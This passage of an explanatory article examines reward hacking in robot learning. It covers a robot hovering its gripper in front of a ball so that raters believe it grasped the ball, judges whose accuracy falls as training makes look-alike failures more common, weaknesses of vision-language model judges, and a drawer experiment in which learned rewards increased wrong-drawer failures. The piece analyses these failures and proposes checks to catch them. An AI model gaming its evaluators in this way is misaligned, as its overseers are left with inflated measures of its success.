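If the two pictures look the same, *g* equals *h* and hovering scores higher. With a belief of 0.8, the scores are 0.48 for grasping and 0.76 for hovering. With a belief of 0.4, they are 0.24 and 0.38. Doubt lowers both scores in the same proportion, so telling raters to be stricter doesn't change which scores higher unless they can see a difference. Partial credit for near misses doesn't help either, because grasping would overtake hovering only if an obvious miss scored more than an apparent grasp.

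Hovering is deceptive inflation because it raises the apparent return by making raters overestimate it. If *g* is below 1, hovering also meets the definition of overjustification, since a policy that never grasps anything has no real grasps for raters to underestimate. Calling it overjustification is misleading, though, because the robot isn't giving anyone better information.

Grasping scores higher only if *h* is less than 0.63 times *g* (0.60 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63). This limit depends on how often real grasping succeeds.

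| Success rate of real grasping | Grasping wins if *h* ÷ *g* is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Suppose a drop line or a second camera makes raters believe an image of a hovering gripper only 40 per cent as much as they believe a real grasp. That reduction is enough for training to favour real grasps if the robot's attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, but far too little if they succeed 10 per cent of the time, so harder tasks need better visual aids.

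Hovering can also score higher than attempting a grasp early in training, even on an easy task. A robot that could eventually succeed nine times out of ten may at first succeed only once in ten, and if hovering scores higher then, the robot may never practise grasping enough to improve. Demonstrations raise the initial success rate, so they make the limit easier to meet. This may have helped Luo and colleagues, who combined demonstrations with a mostly fixed success classifier.

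A team can estimate both beliefs before training by showing raters staged examples of real grasps and hovering hands and recording the share of each that they pass. The calculation then gives the success rate above which grasping earns more reward than hovering. If raters pass 98 per cent of real grasps and 40 per cent of hovering hands, the ratio is 0.41, and the robot must succeed in more than 39 per cent of its attempts to grasp.

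### Why accuracy measured before training expires

A more common precaution is to test the judge, whether a person or a reward model, on a sample of attempts before training. The result applies to the attempts the robot was making at that time. The table shows an invented example with 100 attempts before training and 100 after.

| | Before: attempts | Before: judged successful | After: attempts | After: judged successful |
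|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual successes | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Look-alike failures | 4 | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Obvious failures | 76 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 100 | 80 |

Before training, the judge makes 3 mistakes and is 97 per cent accurate. Afterwards it makes 30 and is 70 per cent accurate. The judge is the same and still passes three quarters of look-alike failures, but training has made those failures ten times as common. The robot's real successes have also risen, from 20 to 50, but a team that counts only judged successes would believe they had risen from 23 to 80.

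*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls this kind of mismatch a reward-model generalization gap. It is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the trained policy's output. The gap for the pass-or-fail labels in the example is 27 percentage points.

Research on language models has found similar problems. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models that were accurate on text from other sources but inaccurate on the policy's own output tended to cause reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that errors among the highest-scoring outputs affect training most, and that comparing average scores can miss them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model must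 be reliable on the outputs that training will favour, which a test on existing data can't guarantee.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general point in the title of a theoretical paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the difference in true value between the best policy and the one that training produces. The grasping example shows how training error can be low while regret is high. If the judge had passed all four look-alikes before training, it would still have been 96 per cent accurate. But a policy that only hovers could score 0.95 with that judge without ever grasping the ball. If the best available policy grasps it 60 per cent of the time, the regret is 0.60, the maximum possible. With one look-alike in every thousand attempts instead of four in every hundred, the judge would be 99.9 per cent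 accurate and the possible regret would be the same.

The share of look-alike failures that the judge passes is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how common such failures are. But the test in the example contained only four, and the judge passed three of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. A team would have to stage many more look-alikes to get a useful estimate. Even then, the rate could rise during training, because the robot may learn to produce a kind of look-alike that nobody thought to stage.

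### Errors that more raters can and can't remove

A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, is as likely to favour one attempt as another, while a systematic error pushes judgments in the same direction each time. If five raters each independently misjudge an ordinary clip one time in five, their majority vote is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time.

A look-alike failure is different because most raters get it wrong. If each rater has a 75 per cent chance of judging it a success, a majority of five will do so 90 per cent of the time. Voting favours the answer each rater is more likely to give, even if it is wrong.

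Requiring all five raters to agree looks more promising. In the table, each rater is also assumed to reject 5 per cent of real grasps, independently of the others. The last column shows the results if three quarters of look-alikes fool every rater and the rest fool nobody.

| Rule | Real grasps passed | Look-alikes passed, raters fooled independently | Look-alikes passed, raters fooled together |
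|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 90% | 75% |
| All five must agree | 77% | 24% | 75% |

If raters are fooled independently, requiring unanimity lowers the ratio of *h* to *g* to 0.31. That is low enough for training to favour grasping at a success rate of 60 per cent, but not at 10 per cent. If the same pictures fool everyone, requiring unanimity only rejects more real grasps. Raters who watch from the same camera probably fall somewhere between these cases, and a team can't use the average pass rate alone to tell where.

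*JABER* (2026) describes a way to check labels that accounts for this. When several human or AI judges support a label, the method considers two explanations: the label is correct, or it is wrong and the judges share a bias. It then chooses the check that best distinguishes between them. For the hovering hand, a side view would be more useful than a sixth opinion based on the front view.

A reward model is also more likely to learn a shared error than an individual one. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves this for preferences between texts. A bias that all annotators share depends only on the prompt and the response, so a learned reward can include it. How an individual annotator deviates from that bias depends on who is judging, which the policy never observes. The robot's reward model receives the picture but not the rater's name, so it can learn that a hand in front of the ball scores well, but not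 that a particular rater is generous.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for raters' working conditions. Neural networks often learn well despite many random errors in their labels, but ordinary training doesn't remove a systematic error, and a larger dataset may not help. Random errors still do some harm when labels are scarce, because some attempts get scores that are too high by chance, and training then favours those attempts. Further judgments of the same attempts will usually bring their scores down.

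### Modelling what the rater believes

If the software had a model of what raters believed, it could correct for their mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain the idea with the 2017 robot. Suppose a rater praises a hovering hand, and we know that she thinks it has grasped the ball. We can then infer from her praise that grasping is good, and the software can reward grasping instead of hovering.

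Lang and colleagues tried this in their installation problems by giving the software the simulated rater's exact beliefs. The software then found the best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth setting, the software still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting fit several rewards.

The same ambiguity can arise with grasping. Suppose a rater thinks a picture is equally likely to show a grasp or a hovering hand, and scores it 0.5. Values of 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering would explain her score, but so would the reverse, or 0.5 for each. If every attempt she sees looks like this, no number of ratings will show which values are right. A single clip from the side can show this if she sees that the robot has the ball and scores the attempt 1. Hovering must then be worth 0, even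 though she still can't recognise it from the front.

Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a rater overlooks a security flaw in one piece of code. Her feedback doesn't show whether such flaws are good or bad until she also judges code in which she notices one. The method works if her beliefs about the recordings, taken together, cover every combination of relevant features that can occur. This requires her to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time.

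They also study a simplified version of the robot-hand case, in which a hand has to press a button on a grid of four squares. The rater looks from below, so she can't tell whether the hand is on the button's square or the one behind it. Her feedback is still enough to work out the right reward, provided the software assumes that mirror-image positions have the same value. Without that assumption, a reward that favours a press in one position and penalises it in the mirror image could fit her feedback equally well.

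These results require a good description of the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this description cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Beliefs also differ between people, and nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs using a smaller number of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball.

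Modelling the rater's beliefs helps only when the reward model has information that the rater lacked. Once the software has inferred that grasping is worth 1 and hovering 0, it still has to classify each new attempt as one or the other. In a simulator, it can use the positions of the hand and the ball. On a physical robot with the same single camera as the rater, it can't distinguish the two, just as the rater couldn't.

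Lang and Forré suggest doing this with a large pretrained AI model. The software would fit a reward to the model's internal representation of what the rater saw, then apply that reward to the model's representation of the full record. For example, a robotics team could fit the reward to front-camera video, then score attempts using side cameras and force readings as well. This would work only if the model represents "holding the ball" the same way in both kinds of data. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré leave experiments to later work.

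### Showing the rater more

It is usually simpler to give raters the missing information. In the hovering calculation, a side view lowers *h* and leaves *g* almost unchanged. But the limit of 0.63 applies to whichever look-alike fools raters most, which may no longer be the hovering hand once the team adds a camera. It might be a ball wedged against the wall of a bin, which could look like a grasp from both cameras. Adding observations works if the new views expose the failures that arise in later training as well as the one that prompted the change.

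If the better view is expensive, the team can use it for only some attempts. Lang and colleagues mention mixing costly full observations with cheap partial ones. Suppose raters pass everything that looks right, but a reliable check replaces their verdict on a random share of attempts. Grasping still scores 0.60, while hovering scores 0.95 multiplied by the unchecked share. Grasping scores higher than hovering when the checks cover more than 37 per cent of attempts. If grasping succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the checks would have to cover more than 89 per cent.

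Penalising false successes reduces the number of checks needed. If each false success caught by a check scores −5 instead of 0, it is enough to check about 6 per cent of attempts when the success rate is 60 per cent, and 15 per cent when it is 10 per cent. The check must then be very reliable, because any real grasp it wrongly rejects also receives the penalty. As with the suspicious rater in the installation problem, training might favour grasps that are easy to verify over grasps that hold well.

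### Asking throughout training

Fresh judgments help only if raters can see the mistake. In the example with 100 attempts, raters judging a new batch after training would see 40 look-alikes instead of 4, and would pass 30 of them. The reward model would then have ten times as many wrong judgments to learn from.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a way to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, without new labels. It reuses the old judgments, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current output. This improved results for summarisation and chatbots. In the grasping example, each of the four original look-alikes would count about ten times as much as before. The reward model would then better predict raters' judgments of the new attempts, including their mistake of passing three quarters of the look-alikes.

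Raters might do better if the team told them how the robot was behaving. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, even if she never watched an attempt, but they call this case unrealistic. More practically, the team could tell raters that 30 of the last 80 apparent grasps were false. Raters could then lower their belief that any apparent grasp was real to 50 ÷ 80, or 0.63. Their average score would be right for the current policy, but they would doubt real grasps and hovering hands equally, so a policy that hovered more often would still score higher. To prevent this, raters would need to know how often each policy really succeeds, and the team would have to measure that without relying on the raters' judgments.

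## Using vision-language models as judges of success

A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, far more than most teams have time to watch. Laboratories therefore increasingly use a vision-language model, which takes images or video and text as input and answers in text, to judge whether attempts succeeded. They may use its verdicts as a reward, or to select recordings for a training set, rank policies or decide whether a robot should try again. Navasardyan and colleagues note that laboratories typically treat these verdicts as ground truth and rarely test the judge thoroughly first.

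The main attraction of vision-language models as judges is that they are fast and cheap. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge that takes about a quarter of a second per attempt on one graphics processor and costs roughly 19 US cents per 1,000 attempts. At that speed, it could judge a catalogue of 68,555 attempts in about five hours, not counting the time to download and decode the video. A person watching all 501 hours of recordings at normal speed would need more than twelve working weeks.

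### From frames to a verdict

The judge receives the robot's instruction, such as "pick up the spoon", and usually a few frames from the recording. RoboJev uses ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. In a 30-second attempt, the ten frames are 3.3 seconds apart, so a three-second hold could fall between two of them.

Some judges give a score instead of answering in words. RoboJev calculates the probability of success from the numbers the model assigns to the answers "true" and "false". If the number for "true" is higher by *d*, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/0.9)), apart from a tiny correction. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.90. Chen chose the 0.9 by fitting the probabilities to attempts with known outcomes, and counts any probability above 0.5 as a success.

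### Failures made from successes

A judge needs examples of failure to learn to recognize it, but public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successful demonstrations into examples of failure in two ways.

1. They kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video shows a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure for cleaning the pot. Language models described each video, wrote the new instructions and checked that the scores fitted.
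2. They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

Each example has a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Of the 45,072 training examples, 7,337 came from RoboArena, where human evaluators had scored real attempts. The original demonstrations all got a 5, on the assumption that they had succeeded. That is risky, since about 15 per cent of Cabi and colleagues' demonstrations hadn't completed the task.

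A video with a changed instruction still shows a robot completing its original task. Such videos can train a judge to detect the wrong object or destination, but not a gripper that looks full and is actually empty. The prompt for scores 2 to 4 also included an instruction for the language model to avoid conditions such as "release the gripper" or "not in contact with the robot". Examples of failed grasps therefore had to come mainly from RoboArena.

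Lee and colleagues made two RoboReward models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, by training versions of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on the examples. They tested both, along with 20 other models, on 2,831 test examples and measured the average difference between each model's score and the correct one. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, 0.665 points, down from 0.892 before training. Policies trained on its scores improved, though less than policies trained on human verdicts.

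One person checked every test example and discarded those with unjustified scores. But the checker could see the proposed score and the reasons GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, gave for accepting it, which may have made mistakes harder to notice. GPT-5 mini, which also helped write the changed instructions, came second in the test with an error of 0.691.

Another comparison suggests that training on invented failures helped less than the ranking implies. Leaving them out raised the smaller model's error on the whole test from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the 1,000 test attempts from RoboArena, where the failures were real, its error barely changed, at 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that invented failures help a judge generalise to more robots and scenes. That may be true, but the test doesn't measure whether the judge would recognise real failures on those robots,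 because the other failures in it came from the same process as the training examples.

### Learning from a million recordings

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The judge takes eight frames and estimates the robot's progress and whether the task is complete. When given two recordings, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

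The progress labels required almost no human work. In a successful demonstration, labeled progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The label depends only on elapsed time, so it rises whether or not the fingers have touched anything. For most failures nobody knows what the progress should be, so Robometer learns from them through comparisons. Software pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a video that fits the instruction with one that doesn't, or a successful video with a copy that runs partly backwards. The way each pair is built determines which video is better, so no rater has to watch them.

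Liang and colleagues tested whether the scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons without recorded failures raised it to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50. The test used scenes and some robots that were new to the judge, so the gain from recorded failures is better evidence than RoboReward's gain on invented ones.

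Robometer's training data also include the RoboReward examples, along with any mistakes in their labels. Liang and colleagues warn that the judge cannot directly measure contact forces or grasp stability, and may miss failures that depend on them until the consequences are visible.

### Thirteen judges on unfamiliar recordings

Developers usually test a judge on recordings from the same source as its training data. Navasardyan and colleagues created FailBench to find out how well judges do on recordings from other sources. Twelve of its 14 sources show real robots and two show simulations. Of the 2,197 attempts, 1,176 are failures, and about three quarters of those happened naturally. The rest are mostly staged mistakes or altered recordings, which may contain traces that a judge can learn to recognise.

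The judges received video, or 32 still frames if they couldn't process video. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The overall figure is the mean over 13 sources. It excludes one source that contains only failures, because balanced accuracy can't be calculated without successes.

| Judge | Type | Overall | Contact-rich assembly |
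|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
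| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Even the best judge misjudged about one attempt in four. All five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. Each also scored lower than the general model it was built from, although Guardian and FailSense did so by less than half a percentage point.

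Specialised training made Guardian a better judge of its developers' own recordings but a worse judge, on average, of other recordings. On the two sources its developers had released, it scored 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 for its base model, InternVL3-8B. On the other eleven sources, it averaged 0.60 and the base model averaged 0.64.

RoboFAC's published accuracy of 80.6 per cent is explained by the high share of failures in its original test, about 80 per cent of attempts. A judge that answered "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On 60 FailBench recordings from the same source, RoboFAC recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes.

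RoboReward learned to give scores from 1 to 5, so its result may partly depend on how Navasardyan and colleagues turned scores into verdicts. But it did no better than its base model even on clips from its own benchmark, where both scored 0.71. A lower average error in the scores doesn't guarantee better decisions about success and failure.

### Why contact is harder than movement

Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges do well when success depends on which object moved and where, but perform close to chance when it depends on contact. Small gaps are even less visible to a judge than to a human rater, because the software often shrinks the picture first. The Robometer team reduced its training images to 240 pixels on the shorter side, which would halve the width and height of a 640 by 480 picture. At that resolution, in the earlier example of a cube 1 metre from the camera, a 10 cm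 lift would move the cube 30 pixels. A 5 mm gap beside a finger would be 1.5 pixels wide, and a 1 mm gap would be 0.3 pixels wide.

The assembly recordings show people controlling a robot arm as it fits and removes parts on a standard task board. The best score was 0.60, but it comes from only 124 attempts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.69. In a later run, Gemma scored 0.61 on the same recordings. Contact may not be the only difficulty, since the parts are small and a judge may need to know how they fit together.

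The evidence that contact causes the errors is weaker than the benchmark's summary suggests. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't label the attempts by whether their outcome depended on contact, and they describe the distinction as their interpretation of the examples they inspected. Some failed grasps are also easy to recognise because the object stays on the table after the hand leaves. A part that stops just short of its socket may be harder to spot. In the RoboFAC recordings, a third of the failures were grasping errors and Gemma still scored 0.95, although those failures were staged.

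### Success as the default answer

Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected some of the errors by hand, mostly those of Gemma, which outputs its reasoning before its verdict. They followed no fixed procedure and covered a small share of the errors, so the inspection shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

In one case that closely resembles the hovering hand of 2017, a robot had to put some grapes in a box. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers, but two other cameras showed them still on the table, and the fingers had never closed. Extra views help a model only if it uses one to correct another, and Gemma did not do so here. It received all three views, wrote that the grapes were "now inside the gripper jaws" and answered "success".

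In another recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but Gemma gave a verdict of success without resolving it. Gemma also judged that a bolt was inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

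In these examples, the model treated an attempt as successful unless something proved it had failed. RoboFAC and ViFailback, by contrast, answered "failure" to almost everything. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, probably in part because difficult attempts prompt more reasoning.

### Cropping to the decisive region

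The part of the picture that decides the outcome is often tiny, so Navasardyan and colleagues tried removing the rest. They gave a model four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that mattered. The software cropped pictures from fixed cameras to that rectangle and left those from moving cameras uncropped. They then ran the judge as before.

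With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 on one simulated source but fell on three of the 13 sources. On the assembly recordings, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. With Gemma as the judge and Gemini drawing the rectangles, cropping raised the mean from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle, which adds no detail, raised it to 0.784, while enlarging the cropped picture gave only 0.774. Cropping can direct a model to the fingertips, but it can't show a gap that the camera didn't capture.

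Combining judges also helped little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model in that comparison, and cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

### What FailBench leaves open

FailBench takes its labels from its sources, which don't all define failure the same way. In one source, Navasardyan and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if any frame was labeled "anomalous", so a robot that made a mistake and recovered would still count as failing. Another source has no documentation of how its labels were verified, and the team reviewed those recordings itself. Some apparent errors by the judges may therefore be errors in the labels.

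Four sources recorded force or sound, but the judges received only pictures and text. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model could judge contact better with these signals, which robots can already provide. It also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, some of which Chen tested in October.

### RoboJev and newer general models

Chen built RoboJev by training JEV-27B-VL, a vision-language model already adapted to making decisions, on 52,598 robot recordings. The main test used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, from recording sessions left out of training. RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for the original model on the same frames. A second test used 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not in the robot training data.

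| Judge | Main-camera frames | SO-101 | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, before robot training | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's advantage over its base model disappeared on unfamiliar robots, much as Guardian's did outside its home sources. Even on the SO-101, RoboJev scored 92.5 per cent on two tasks left out of its robot training, below GPT-6 Astra's 96.3 per cent. The general models might have done better with ten frames, so the table isn't a fair comparison between them and RoboJev.

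Chen's test also doesn't show that newer general models judge better than those in FailBench, because the two studies selected different attempts from the same two collections. On the SO-101 collection, GPT-6 Astra scored 93 per cent in Chen's test, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 per cent in FailBench. On the collection from unfamiliar laboratories, however, Astra scored 78 per cent and Gemini 83 per cent. Testing the new models on FailBench itself, with the same frames, would settle the question.

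Astra did well on the pair of tasks left out of training, although one of them, placing a ring on a peg, involves contact. A ring around a peg is easy to see in the final picture. Whether contact leaves a visible result probably matters more than whether the task involves contact.

Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for physical reasoning, and its training included estimating a robot's progress. In Lee and colleagues' test, it ranked 11th of 22, with an average error of 0.906 points. Google's general model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a slightly lower error overall (0.851) but a higher one on the real attempts from RoboArena (1.234, compared with 1.002 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5). Neither result is strong evidence about Google's later models.

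### Sensitivity to wording

"Pick up the spoon" and "lift the spoon off the table" mean nearly the same thing, so a judge should give the same verdict for both. Chen calls sensitivity to rephrasing a known failure of vision-language reward models and cites RoboRMBench, a 2026 benchmark devoted to it. Chen did not test whether RoboJev has this problem.

A team can measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on wording without knowing which attempts succeeded. It writes two instructions with the same meaning, runs the judge on the same attempts with each, and counts how often the verdict changes. When the two verdicts differ, one must be wrong, so the judge's average error rate across the two wordings is at least half the share of attempts where the verdict changed.

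Rewording tests need care because a small change can alter the task. "Pick up the spoon and hold it for three seconds" is stricter than "pick up the spoon", so the correct verdict may differ. RoboReward's training with altered instructions encourages the model to respond to such differences, but a judge's verdict also has to stay the same when the rewording doesn't change the task.

### Models compared with people

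Lee and colleagues compared models' scores with human evaluators' scores for the same RoboArena attempts. The larger RoboReward model's scores differed from the evaluators' by 0.768 points on average. The evaluators stood beside the robot, while the model saw only the recording, so some of the difference may come from what the camera missed.

Chen compared RoboJev's judgements with one person's labels for 200 videos shared by robot users. They matched on 126 of the 135 videos that the person considered clear, or 93.3 per cent. The person couldn't determine the outcome of the other 65, so Chen left those out of the accuracy figure. RoboJev has to give a probability even for these, and it has no separate way to indicate that the picture doesn't show enough to judge.

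Both comparisons treat the human answer as correct, so neither can show whether the model or the person is more accurate. Finding out would require having the model and the person judge the same recordings, then checking their answers against a physical measurement.

### Old errors in new labels

A model trained on human verdicts can learn the raters' mistakes, as the 2017 reward model probably did. Replacing the raters with other models doesn't remove this risk. About a fifth of RoboJev's training recordings have labels from general models. Chen kept such a recording only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on the outcome and both were at least 90 per cent confident, and discarded it if Claude Opus 5.5 gave the opposite verdict. If all the models mistake a hovering hand for a grasp, the recording passes this filter and RoboJev trains on the wrong label as if it were reliable. The filter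 also removes many of the ambiguous attempts that might teach a judge to be cautious.

Using a model as a judge also requires a cut-off between success and failure, which can be hard to set for unfamiliar robots. In Chen's test on such robots, Robometer ranked attempts much better than it classified them. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 82 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8 per cent with the cut-off at 0.5. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on these robots. They differed from the actual success rates by about 15 percentage points on average, up from 3 on the SO-101, and were often too low. Chen suggests choosing the cut-off with labelled attempts from the new setting, so someone still has to check whether those attempts succeeded.

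## Checking judged success against what the robot did

A team can compare judged success with the physical outcome before, during and after training. Checking before training takes the least effort, because it needs only attempts by the untrained or lightly trained policy that the team starts with. This check can show which failures the reward would make more common, but not which new ones the policy might learn later.

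### When success and failure rise together

In the preprint *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, the judge trained on more than a million recordings. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. The upper drawer started partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled that drawer more than 20 millimetres further without opening the middle one. The simulator recorded these outcomes, and Robometer had no access to them.

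Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, averaged over five runs, but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Five more runs instead used the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. In those runs, success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both sets of runs used the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, so the difference comes from the reward. Training against RoboReward had a similar effect to training against Robometer, with wrong-drawer failures up by 11.6 points.

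Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training. For each reward, they tested three policies for 40 trials each, or 120 trials in total. They also tested the starting policy for 120 trials. The last row of the table is for a repaired version of the reward, explained below.

| Reward used in training | Simulator: success | Simulator: wrong drawer | Physical arm: success | Physical arm: wrong drawer |
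|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the physical arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the policies trained on the true outcome. The 95 per cent interval for that difference is about 4 to 25 points, so the Robometer policies clearly made this mistake more often, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

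### Why the usual checks passed

Teams commonly trust a reward model if its scores separate successes from failures and the robot's success rate rises during training, both of which happened here.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539 for separating them from wrong-drawer failures.

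Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.85, despite being only 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures, because those made up just 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 per cent. Against the rest, in most of which the robot achieved little, its AUROC was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. A reward model can therefore score well overall while barely distinguishing successes from the one kind of failure that training will make more common.

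Robometer's scores seem to reflect whether a drawer has opened, but not whether it is the right one. Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer and rescored the same recordings. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training looks for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At the best policy, making any attempt slightly more likely must bring no further gain. The attempt's score *r* must therefore equal the added penalty, β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every attempt. Solving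 for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × e^(*r*/β) ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every attempt gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller β means stronger training.

The same formula works for a whole class of attempts, such as wrong-drawer failures. The new share of the class is its old share times its average weight, divided by the average weight of all attempts. When training is weak, *r*/β is small and e^(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β, which gives

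new share ≈ old share × (1 + (class's mean score − overall mean score) ÷ β).

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the average of all attempts, even if success scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why training on human preferences can make chatbots more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

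The table applies the formula to the drawer task with β = 1. For simplicity, it treats every attempt as having the mean score of its class.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 23.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 58.5% |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer. Luo and colleagues did the calculation with the individual scores and chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-drawer failures was too low, perhaps because reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, while training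 also creates new behaviour.

Stronger training can have a different result because the exponential weights then favour the very highest scores. In a more restricted experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot, and wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores. Two runs used a training method called GRPO. Out of 64 attempts, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A team that measured success would notice this drop but could easily miss the earlier stage, when successes and wrong-drawer failures both rise.

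### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a four-step check.

1. Run the starting policy once on the set of situations planned for the evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

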